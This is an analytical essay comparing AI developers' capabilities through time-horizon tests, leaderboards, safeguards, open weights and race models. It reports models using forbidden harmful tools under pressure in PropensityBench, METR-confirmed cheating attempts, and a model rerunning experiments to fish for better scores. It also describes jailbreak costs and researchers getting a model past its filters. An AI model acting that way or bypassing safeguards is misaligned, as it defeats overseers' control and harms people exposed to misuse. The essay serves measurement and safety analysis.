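In June 2025, METR published preliminary results for four models from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. It concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the frontier models of late 2024. Some of the values behind that conclusion are:

| Model | Released | Time horizon in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
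| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 92 | 46 to 169 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 18 to 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 31 | 13 to 64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 29 | 13 to 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 23 | 11 to 42 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 5 | 2 to 11 |

DeepSeek's best model fell between two American models that were six and seven months older. Qwen2.5-72B was much further behind, at about the level GPT-4 had reached 18 months earlier.

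METR may have underestimated the Chinese models because it spent only about one working day finding the best way to run each one, less than it had spent on some earlier models. Cheating hardly affected the results at the time. METR confirmed 15 cheating attempts in DeepSeek-R1-0528's 1,048 runs, and none earned full marks.

The gap between countries was also smaller than one of the gaps between American companies. The forum user tdko gives METR's estimate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as 39 minutes, about a quarter longer than DeepSeek's 31 minutes. OpenAI's o3 figure of 92 minutes is more than twice Google's.

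Ratios between time horizons can mislead, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. DeepSeek's horizon was six times Qwen's, and OpenAI's was only three times DeepSeek's. But OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek may have been the bigger gap in ability, because most of DeepSeek's lead over Qwen fell in the range where difficulty hardly rose.

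### Chinese models since 2025

METR added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the last Chinese model on its dated list, in November 2025. By May 2026 METR had added eight more American models and no Chinese ones. Faisal's account of the November update also names only American models.

METR says that it has limited capacity and gives priority to evaluations that people use to assess autonomy risks, so the lack of tests on newer Chinese models doesn't mean that it considered them too weak. To test an open-weight model, METR also has to find a host that runs the model correctly and agrees not to keep data, because some tasks are private.

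UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed by up to eight months on METR's tasks, but the estimate covers only models released up to late 2025. The autonomy gap between Chinese and American models is therefore largely unmeasured in public for the generation that includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The indirect evidence is mixed. Open-weight models have stalled on long cyber ranges, but Kimi K3 came second on a private test of business projects lasting several weeks.

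### Whether the leaderboards give the same order

For American developers, we can compare time horizons with overall rankings at two dates. "Epoch index" means the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the Arena results are for everyday chat.

| Measure | Winter 2025–26 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | In December's models, OpenAI ahead of Anthropic; in February's, Anthropic ahead of OpenAI | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week |
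| Epoch index | December: Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic | October: Anthropic and OpenAI tied, Google behind |
| Arena | March: Anthropic first | November: Google first, Anthropic 23 points behind, no OpenAI model in the top fifteen |

In early 2026, Arena ratings were consistent with METR's results. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Arena rating, and its time horizon was more than twice that of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released the same day. By autumn, Arena was a poor guide to autonomous ability. Its ratings suggested that OpenAI had fallen well behind, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do tasks that take a person a week. The Epoch index was much closer to METR's results. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place on the index.

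Epoch AI has also used its index to predict time horizons. According to AIgazine, the index explained 92% of the variation in METR's results. The predictions for late 2025 were 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's own estimates were 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 4.8 for Opus 4.5, both nearly twice as long as predicted. But the index put the two models in the same order as METR did, and the ratio between its predictions was almost the same as the ratio between METR's estimates. The close match in ratio was probably luck, because METR's intervals are wide and its tasks changed between the two measurements.

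The same method gives a rough guess for Kimi K3. scaling01 put Kimi K3 at 155.5 on the Epoch index and Claude Fable 5 at 160. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling, Kimi K3's horizon would be a little over half of Fable 5's. This is a reasonable estimate until someone runs the test, but it will be too high if Moonshot trained more heavily for the benchmarks in the index than for long tasks.

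### AI research as a separate ability

A company whose models can do AI research could use them to build better models faster, and its lead might then grow quickly. OpenAI assesses this ability separately from cybersecurity and from biology and chemistry. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in both of those areas, but says that none of them reaches that threshold for AI self-improvement.

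Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, without internet access, to improve on a strong existing method for training a model further after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

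GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement. In July the two models had been first and second on the Artificial Analysis index, about a point apart.

One task can't establish that the two models differ greatly despite their nearly equal scores. Each model's result depended heavily on which ideas it happened to pursue, and another attempt might have gone differently. The results also depended on the marking. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch AI excluded out-of-scope improvements and allowed for how much the method slowed down training. That 20-point drop is larger than the 13-point gap between the two models. The result is much better evidence that neither model could match this piece of human research than that OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic.

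Epoch AI later gave the task to two newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the same approach but stopped after several failed experiments. OpenAI's model did better in both rounds, although the later round tested memory and execution more than invention. The same two models tied at 65% on a different set of tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

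METR's November update included a test of research judgement, in which models had to design an evaluation that METR could use. Faisal reports that none of the designs was good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". Anthropic looks strongest on this task and OpenAI looks strongest on Epoch AI's. There are too few tasks of either kind to tell which company's models are better at AI research.

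METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took a more direct approach, using non-public information from the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. The assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't show whether OpenAI or Google is gaining more from its own models.

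Kimi K3 is close to the frontier in at least one skill used in AI research, which is writing GPU kernels. These are the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips, and efficient ones make experiments faster and cheaper. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was level with Claude Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests how well models write these kernels. In the same month, it was far behind the leading American models at building software exploits. Judging Moonshot by its cyber results would therefore underestimate how much Kimi K3 could help with AI research. But writing fast code for an experiment is a different skill from choosing which experiment to run, and the models in Epoch AI's test struggled with other parts of the work as well as the coding.

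### Whether repeated attempts close the gap

Chinese models are usually cheaper than American ones, so a user might run one several times and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In METR's 2025 data, running DeepSeek-R1-0528 twice would appear to be as good as running o3 once, if the attempts were independent. On a 92-minute task, o3 had a 50% chance of success. The fitted curve gives DeepSeek's model about 33%, which two attempts would raise to 55%. On a 20-minute task, where o3 had an 80% chance, two attempts would raise DeepSeek's model from 57% to 81%.

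But attempts at the same task are not independent draws from the average success rate. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares this pattern with the simple formula, assuming that GPT-5 solves the mixed tasks half the time.

| Attempts | If every task had a 50% chance | With METR's pattern |
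|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 6 | 98% | 66% |

With METR's pattern, no number of attempts would take GPT-5 beyond 67%, because a third of the tasks are out of its reach.

METR doesn't give the same breakdown for DeepSeek's model. Suppose the model always solved a sixth of the 92-minute tasks, solved another third half the time and never solved the rest. Its success rate would be 33% on one attempt and 42% on two, and it would approach o3's 50% only after many attempts. A user could also run o3 more than once, at a higher price.

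The user must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded. In hacking this is often easy, since the attacker either controls the target or doesn't. Kimi K3 completed the range "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. If 10% is its true success rate, nine attempts would give it a 61% chance of completing the range at least once, close to the strongest American models' success rate in a single attempt. The formula is more reasonable here because it uses the success rate on a single target instead of an average over many tasks. But a real company's defenders might notice the first few failures, and extra attempts don't help with exploits the model can't build.

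Repetition is much less useful in research, where the results are noisy. In Epoch AI's test, both models reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This raised the best score by chance without improving the method. A cheaper model run many times would have the same problem, and someone would have to repeat the winning experiment to find out whether the improvement was real.

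## Safeguards, access and unreleased models

Leaderboards can miss a developer's strongest model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

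Arena doesn't seem to have ranked Mythos Preview. Its changelog, which runs to late October, lists hundreds of models but no version of Mythos. The Artificial Analysis index didn't reflect the model either. On 8 April, Buntz (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shared first place on the index with 57 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 53. The index therefore showed Anthropic four points behind, one day after Anthropic announced a model that by the company's own figures led on 17 of 18 benchmarks. Anyone who wanted to compare Mythos Preview with other models had to rely on those figures, on estimates like scaling01's or, later, on government tests.

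Other developers also have models that the public can't use, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems and Moonshot's uncut version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even a company that plans to sell a model has sole access to it for a while. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview to search for software flaws for several weeks before the announcement.

Leaderboards leave out unreleased models, and whether this matters depends on who might do the harm. A criminal can't use a model that only about 200 organisations can reach, unless someone steals it, so released models are the better guide to ordinary crime. But unreleased models matter most for accidents inside the company that built them, which can happen, as one did at OpenAI, and for harm by governments, which may get to use them long before the public does.

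### How release dates change the gap

Suppose two companies finish equally good models on the same day every four months, each model 4 points better than the last. One company releases each model at once, and the other spends two months on safeguards first. The second company then appears 4 points behind for two months and level for the next two, over and over, although the companies are equal throughout.

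Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked first with 64.9 points, nearly 5 ahead of GPT-5.5. (Later in June it scored 60, presumably because the index had changed.) Two months before the release, Anthropic had been four points behind. But scaling01 put Fable 5 within a point of Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic probably already had a model about as good as Fable 5 in April, when it seemed to be trailing. OpenAI and Google may also have had better unreleased models then, so the rankings can't show which developer was really ahead.

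Three days after the launch, the American government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Until 1 July, the best Anthropic model available to most customers was Claude Opus 4.8, which was about level with GPT-5.5. The suspension changed the apparent gap between the developers again, but didn't reduce Anthropic's ability to build models.

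A ranking of released models will probably tend to understate the lead of whichever company is ahead in hacking or biology, because a company has the most reason to withhold a model, or to delay it while working on safeguards, when the model is unusually dangerous. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. Followers hold back too, as Moonshot did when it weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the size of the error is hard to guess.

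### One model under two names

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 passes requests about certain subjects in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and was available only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. Security and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos, and security teams have had three levels of access since October.

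A single trained system can therefore be a mediocre hacker for one customer and an excellent one for another. A leaderboard that tests Fable measures a mixture of two models, and the result depends on how the testers treat the requests that Fable doesn't answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives two sets of scores from the testing company Vals AI:

| Treatment of requests that Fable 5 refused | Overall Vals Index | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Rank on GPQA Diamond |
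|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 answers them | 75.14% | 93.18% | 2nd |
| Count them as failures | 74.92% | 55.56% | 94th |

The overall score barely changed, but on the science questions, Opus 4.8 produced about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. In those subjects, a public test of Fable mostly measures its filters and the model that answers in its place, and gives almost no information about Mythos 5, which independent testers couldn't access.

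Artificial Analysis also let Opus 4.8 answer about 8% of the tasks in its index. This makes sense for buyers, since customers get the same mixture of models. But it means Anthropic ranked first in June with a model that had much of its dangerous ability switched off.

Filters also change after launch. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, it used a stricter filter that mistakenly flags harmless coding requests more often. Arena later removed all votes on Fable 5 from before that date on four of its leaderboards, including the coding one. It gave no reason, but it probably did so because of the stricter filter, since a model that refuses more often will win fewer votes.

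The export controls were a response to doubts about safeguards. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its filters and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. The model was no more capable on 12 June than at launch, but the government's view of how well the safeguards worked had changed enough to take the top-ranked model off the market.

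Anthropic argues that the bypass revealed nothing special. In its own tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted its product back on sale. But others can check much of it because several of the models are public. The government also lifted the controls.

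### Tests with the safeguards off and on

Government testers deal with this problem by measuring capability and safeguards separately. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models in July 2026, it ran the capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards (the filters and monitors around a model). It left every model's refusal training in place.

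As in the Kimi K3 tests, the scores don't measure what the public can use. In CAISI's chart, Opus 4.8 has a higher exploit score than the Chinese model GLM-5.2. But anyone could download the version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested, while ordinary customers couldn't buy the version of Opus 4.8 that it tested. The gap in hacking ability available to the public was therefore smaller than the gap in the chart, and for some tasks GLM-5.2 may have been ahead.

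CAISI then switched the American safeguards back on and tested which requests the models would carry out. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. Security professionals build exploits for legitimate reasons, so refusing every such task would make a model less useful to them, but attackers can leave the malicious purpose out of their requests.

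Ten tasks are too few to show that GLM-5.2 never refuses this kind of work. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about one time in 18. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions much more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Z.ai's online service may have extra filters, so the results apply to people who download the model. Even for them, the results are a minimum for what they could get the model to do, because CAISI used only prompts and did not alter the model.

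### What it costs to get past the safeguards

Closed models also differ widely in how well their safeguards work. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tested four of them under identical conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and other threats. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker with the same tools would spend to find one:

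| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for one that works in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |

In July, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis index, so the most capable of the four models were also the hardest to misuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro had shared first place on the index in April and had beaten every human expert on SecureBio's virology test. Someone with a few hundred dollars who wanted to cause harm would probably have gotten more useful virology advice from it than from the two models that had since overtaken it.

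The $14,000 figure is a minimum for one set of tools. It would deter many amateurs but not a government or a successful criminal gang. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, but found that a skilled person could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. It also measured only whether the models gave harmful answers, which may be wrong or too hard to follow.

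FAR.AI concludes that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, since an attacker refused by one model can try another company's. This is true only if the weakly protected model is capable enough for the attacker's task. A model that can't build a browser exploit is no use to an attacker who needs one, however easy its safeguards are to bypass.

These results are also a reason not to treat all closed models as safe and all open-weight models as dangerous. In July, defeating Grok 4.5's safeguards cost less than a restaurant meal for two. But xAI can improve those safeguards for every user at once. FAR.AI says that defences already exist for every weakness it found, and that other developers are using them.

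### Weights that anyone can download

Moonshot and Z.ai can't do the same for models they have already published. A closed model's filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's computers, so they don't come with the weights. Refusal training is part of the model, so it does, but anyone who has the weights can change them, and UK AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse this way. If Z.ai found that GLM-5.2 was more dangerous than it had thought, it could publish a safer version but couldn't recall the copies people already have.

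Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. UK AISI compared the cost of cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | 45 |

At these prices, $1,000 would pay for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 or about 3,570 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For a gang that tries the same simple break-in on thousands of small companies, this price difference may matter more than a few months' lag in ability. The gang also has to avoid being noticed. Anthropic can look for a customer attacking one company after another and close the account, but no developer is monitoring a model that runs on the gang's own machines.

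An attacker may not be able to get both the lowest price and complete privacy, though. UK AISI used the prices DeepSeek and Z.ai advertise for their own online services, where the companies can see what customers do. Running a large model privately means buying or renting powerful computers, and the cost per task then depends on how heavily they are used.

The figures also cover only tasks that both models could always solve. On harder ones, the average cost of a success is

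cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success

A full attempt at one of UK AISI's cyber ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek's model can succeed at all, it could need 71 times as many attempts per success and still cost no more.

### When the strongest model matters most

The main argument for worrying about the highest-ranked models, whatever their safeguards, is that only the best models can carry out some attacks. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. It also found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By June, Anthropic's partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. A flaw in a popular browser or operating system can expose a huge number of machines,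 so exploiting one may do more damage than thousands of break-ins at small companies.

Anthropic benefits from a reputation for having the most powerful model, but CAISI's tests support its account. Mythos Preview scored far higher at building exploits than any other model in CAISI's comparison with GLM-5.2. The capability gap would matter a great deal if a hostile government stole Mythos Preview or found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

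However, attacks that only the strongest model can carry out soon become possible with other models. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored almost as well on the same exploit test. In the meantime, defenders with early access to the strongest models can repair their software, which UK AISI gives as one reason for measuring the gap between open and closed models. How much this improves security depends on how quickly everyone else installs the repairs.

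Open weights help defenders too. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending private data to another company, and can adapt it to its own systems. Fable's filters are deliberately set to block some harmless requests, and may stop defenders from looking for flaws in their own software. Defenders who relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in June also lost access overnight for at least two weeks. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, so a hospital's security team can keep using it, but so can a criminal who has the same file.

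It is hard to say which effect is larger. Attackers need only one way in, but defenders can test their own systems openly and with better information. On present evidence, open-weight models probably add more to everyday crime against poorly protected targets than closed models with good safeguards do. Attacks on well-protected targets still seem to depend mainly on having one of the best models, and neither danger follows the order of an overall leaderboard.

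### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Safeguards and access matter most when a person wants to misuse a model. When a model works by itself, the danger also depends on its propensity, which is how likely it is to take a harmful action when it can. A very capable model that almost never breaks the rules may be safer to leave unsupervised than a weaker one that often breaks them.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measured this for 12 models in 5,874 simulated tasks involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-replication. Each task gives the model two tools that would do the same job, but the instructions forbid one and explain the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returns an error. The model then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, which might mention a deadline or a threat to replace it. Its score is the percentage of tasks in which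 it ever uses the forbidden tool. Because the tools are simulated, a model can choose the harmful one without having the skill to do the harm itself.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, forbidden tool has a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
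| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Sehwag and colleagues compared these results with the models' Arena ratings. The correlation between a model's rating and its safety, defined as 100 minus its score under pressure, was only about 0.10, so ratings explain about 1% of the differences in safety between models. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool more than seven times as often as o3, but Arena ranked it higher in November 2026 (95th versus 119th).

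With only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The study therefore gives no reason to use popularity as a guide to safe behaviour, though it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated. Hazardous knowledge, by contrast, correlates strongly with general capability.

The percentages aren't forecasts of what the models would do in an office, because the test gives a model up to 156 turns to use the forbidden tool and no other way to finish the job. Sehwag and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 to help write the scenarios, which might have affected those two models' results. Propensity also varies by subject. Under pressure, o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4% of biology tasks and 31% of cybersecurity tasks, so a model with a low average rate could still have a dangerously high rate in one domain.

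In October 2026 Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to track behaviour such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a job. The index comes much closer to measuring propensity than votes on chat answers do. But the sessions involve ordinary work, where a model seldom has the chance to do serious harm.

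## How to form beliefs about who is ahead in a race

Companies and governments act on their beliefs about who is ahead. A company that thinks a rival is close behind may skip tests to release a model sooner, and a government that thinks the same may drop rules it would otherwise keep. A wrong belief about a lead can therefore cause harm regardless of what the models can do.

### How rankings became race claims

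The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call". The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm invested in AI start-ups and opposed strict regulation of them, called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less impressed. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he judged V3, the model underneath R1, to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China.

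That October, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used government tests to argue that America was winning. Tom's Hardware quotes his post saying that "DeepSeek lags far behind, especially in cyber and software engineering". CAISI, which ran the tests, is part of Lutnick's department. It tested DeepSeek's R1 and V3.1 models but not V3.2, which DeepSeek had just released.

The same thing happened faster with Kimi K3. On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the model, Axios wrote that America's lead was "shrinking by the month". It also warned that the model had been out for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. By the next day, Axios reported that the lead was gone.

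Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, pointed to Kimi K3's first place in Arena's front-end coding votes, then blamed bans on new data centres and a push for government approval of new models. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks already opposed that proposal and could use the ranking to argue against it, but a ranking of website code is weak evidence about whether the proposal is wise.

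Moonshot said that Kimi K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, but the company had reasons to look strong. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), investors had valued it at over $20 billion in May, and it was reportedly preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong.

A week after Kimi K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI found that it was far behind the best American models at hacking. Lutnick cited the result as proof that the United States still led in frontier AI. He made the reverse of the usual mistake by drawing a conclusion about the whole race from a few hacking tests, as Sacks had from a ranking of website code.

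Others in Washington read the evidence differently. Cotton (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Lutnick that America led in the best closed models but that Chinese progress showed "alarming gaps". The Democratic representative Khanna (2026) pointed out that, in the same hacking assessment, Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. He also asked Lutnick about press reports that the White House had removed two of CAISI's leaders and that CAISI had been unable to publish some of its assessments. If those reports are right, the public may see a biased selection of results even when each published test is sound.

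People who gain from a claim can still be right. Lutnick was right that Kimi K3 trailed in hacking, and Sacks was right that voters preferred its website code. Interconnects, a newsletter by a researcher who has built open-weight models, observes that a model's makers gain by exaggerating what it can do and their competitors gain by exaggerating its risks. Both exaggerations make a trailing model look more capable, so when a Chinese developer and its American rivals agree that its model is strong, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

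### The missile gap

American politicians made a mistake of this kind in the late 1950s. The rocket that carried Sputnik into orbit was also the first Soviet missile able to reach the United States. The launch showed what one rocket could do, but it was poor evidence of how many the Soviet Union had. American intelligence analysts soon projected hundreds of Soviet missiles within a few years. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest figures. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in the 1960 presidential election.

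In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed the launch sites, a new National Intelligence Estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25. The gap was in America's favour, but Kennedy had already asked Congress to pay for a larger missile force.

No single photograph will settle who leads in AI, because the abilities of AI models are much harder to measure than missiles are to count. But like someone reading a leaderboard, the people estimating missile numbers in the 1950s had to guess at the capability that mattered from one impressive public demonstration.

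### Why a small gap can be dangerous

*Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest x − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

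A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. That is worth doing if

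s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ / e

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is

1 − Δ / e

When e is 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 gives 90%. Close races are more dangerous because the leader can take fewer precautions without falling behind.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compare three information conditions. In one, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last everybody knows everything. These are the average chances of disaster for two teams:

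| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that knows nothing only slightly improves its chance of winning when it cuts safety a little. A team that knows it is neck and neck with its rival can win the race with the same small cut, and a team that knows it is weak has to take big risks to have any chance. But knowing the rival's capability as well as one's own can be safer than knowing only one's own, as it is in the last row, because some leaders discover that they have time to spare.

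The model assumes that whatever the teams know is correct, but its formulas can also show what happens when the leader misjudges the gap. Suppose e is 1 and the true lead is 0.6, but the leader reads a leaderboard and thinks it is 0.1. The leader needlessly cuts its safety level from 0.6 to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 90%. If the true lead is 0.1 and the leader thinks it is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and a well-informed follower wins with a level just under 0.5. The chance of disaster is about 50%, lower than if both teams had known the truth, but the leader loses the race.

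In this model, underestimating a lead is bad for everyone, while overestimating it is mainly bad for the leader. Preference leaderboards tend to make the leading AI models look close together, so people who use them to judge the race are more likely to underestimate a lead.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualify the result about information in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a small lead makes a team more likely to win but doesn't guarantee victory. When capabilities are revealed, teams that discover they are close take more risks, and teams that discover they are far apart take fewer. The second effect can be larger, especially when a small lead isn't decisive. AI development so far looks more like this model than like a race with a single finish line, since companies have repeatedly lost and regained the lead.

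Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also assume that teams interpret their information correctly. A team may be uncertain about its rival, but it knows how uncertain it should be. Neither model includes a biased public signal that everyone believes. The models therefore support publishing accurate measurements in some cases, but they don't support publishing a leaderboard and letting readers treat it as a measurement of something else.

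The assumption that safety work always slows a developer down is also debatable. Some safety work makes a product more reliable, and a serious accident can take a model off the market. To the extent that these benefits make up for the lost speed, a mistaken belief about the gap does less damage than the formulas imply.

### Which measure fits which question

"Who is ahead?" is too vague to have one answer. These are some of the decisions that depend on it and the measures that fit them best:

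| Question | Measure to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How long do defenders have before anyone can run a hacking model as good as today's best? | Forward-looking lag of open-weight models on cyber tests | It requires a forecast, and one new release can overturn it |
| Which models add most to misuse now? | Capability with safeguards as deployed, and the cost of getting past them | Filters and jailbreaks change quickly |
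| Can a developer or a country afford to slow down? | Rivals' unreleased models and the forward-looking lag | Most of the evidence is secret |
| Whose models could most help a state biological weapons programme? | Trials with experts, comparing developers | Nobody has published one |
| Who will win customers? | Preference ratings and overall indexes, with prices | They show little about danger |

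Defenders should plan for the shortest plausible lag, since GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits months earlier than a general index had suggested. If they repair software too late, they may lose control of their network, which is worse than spending some money on repairs too early.

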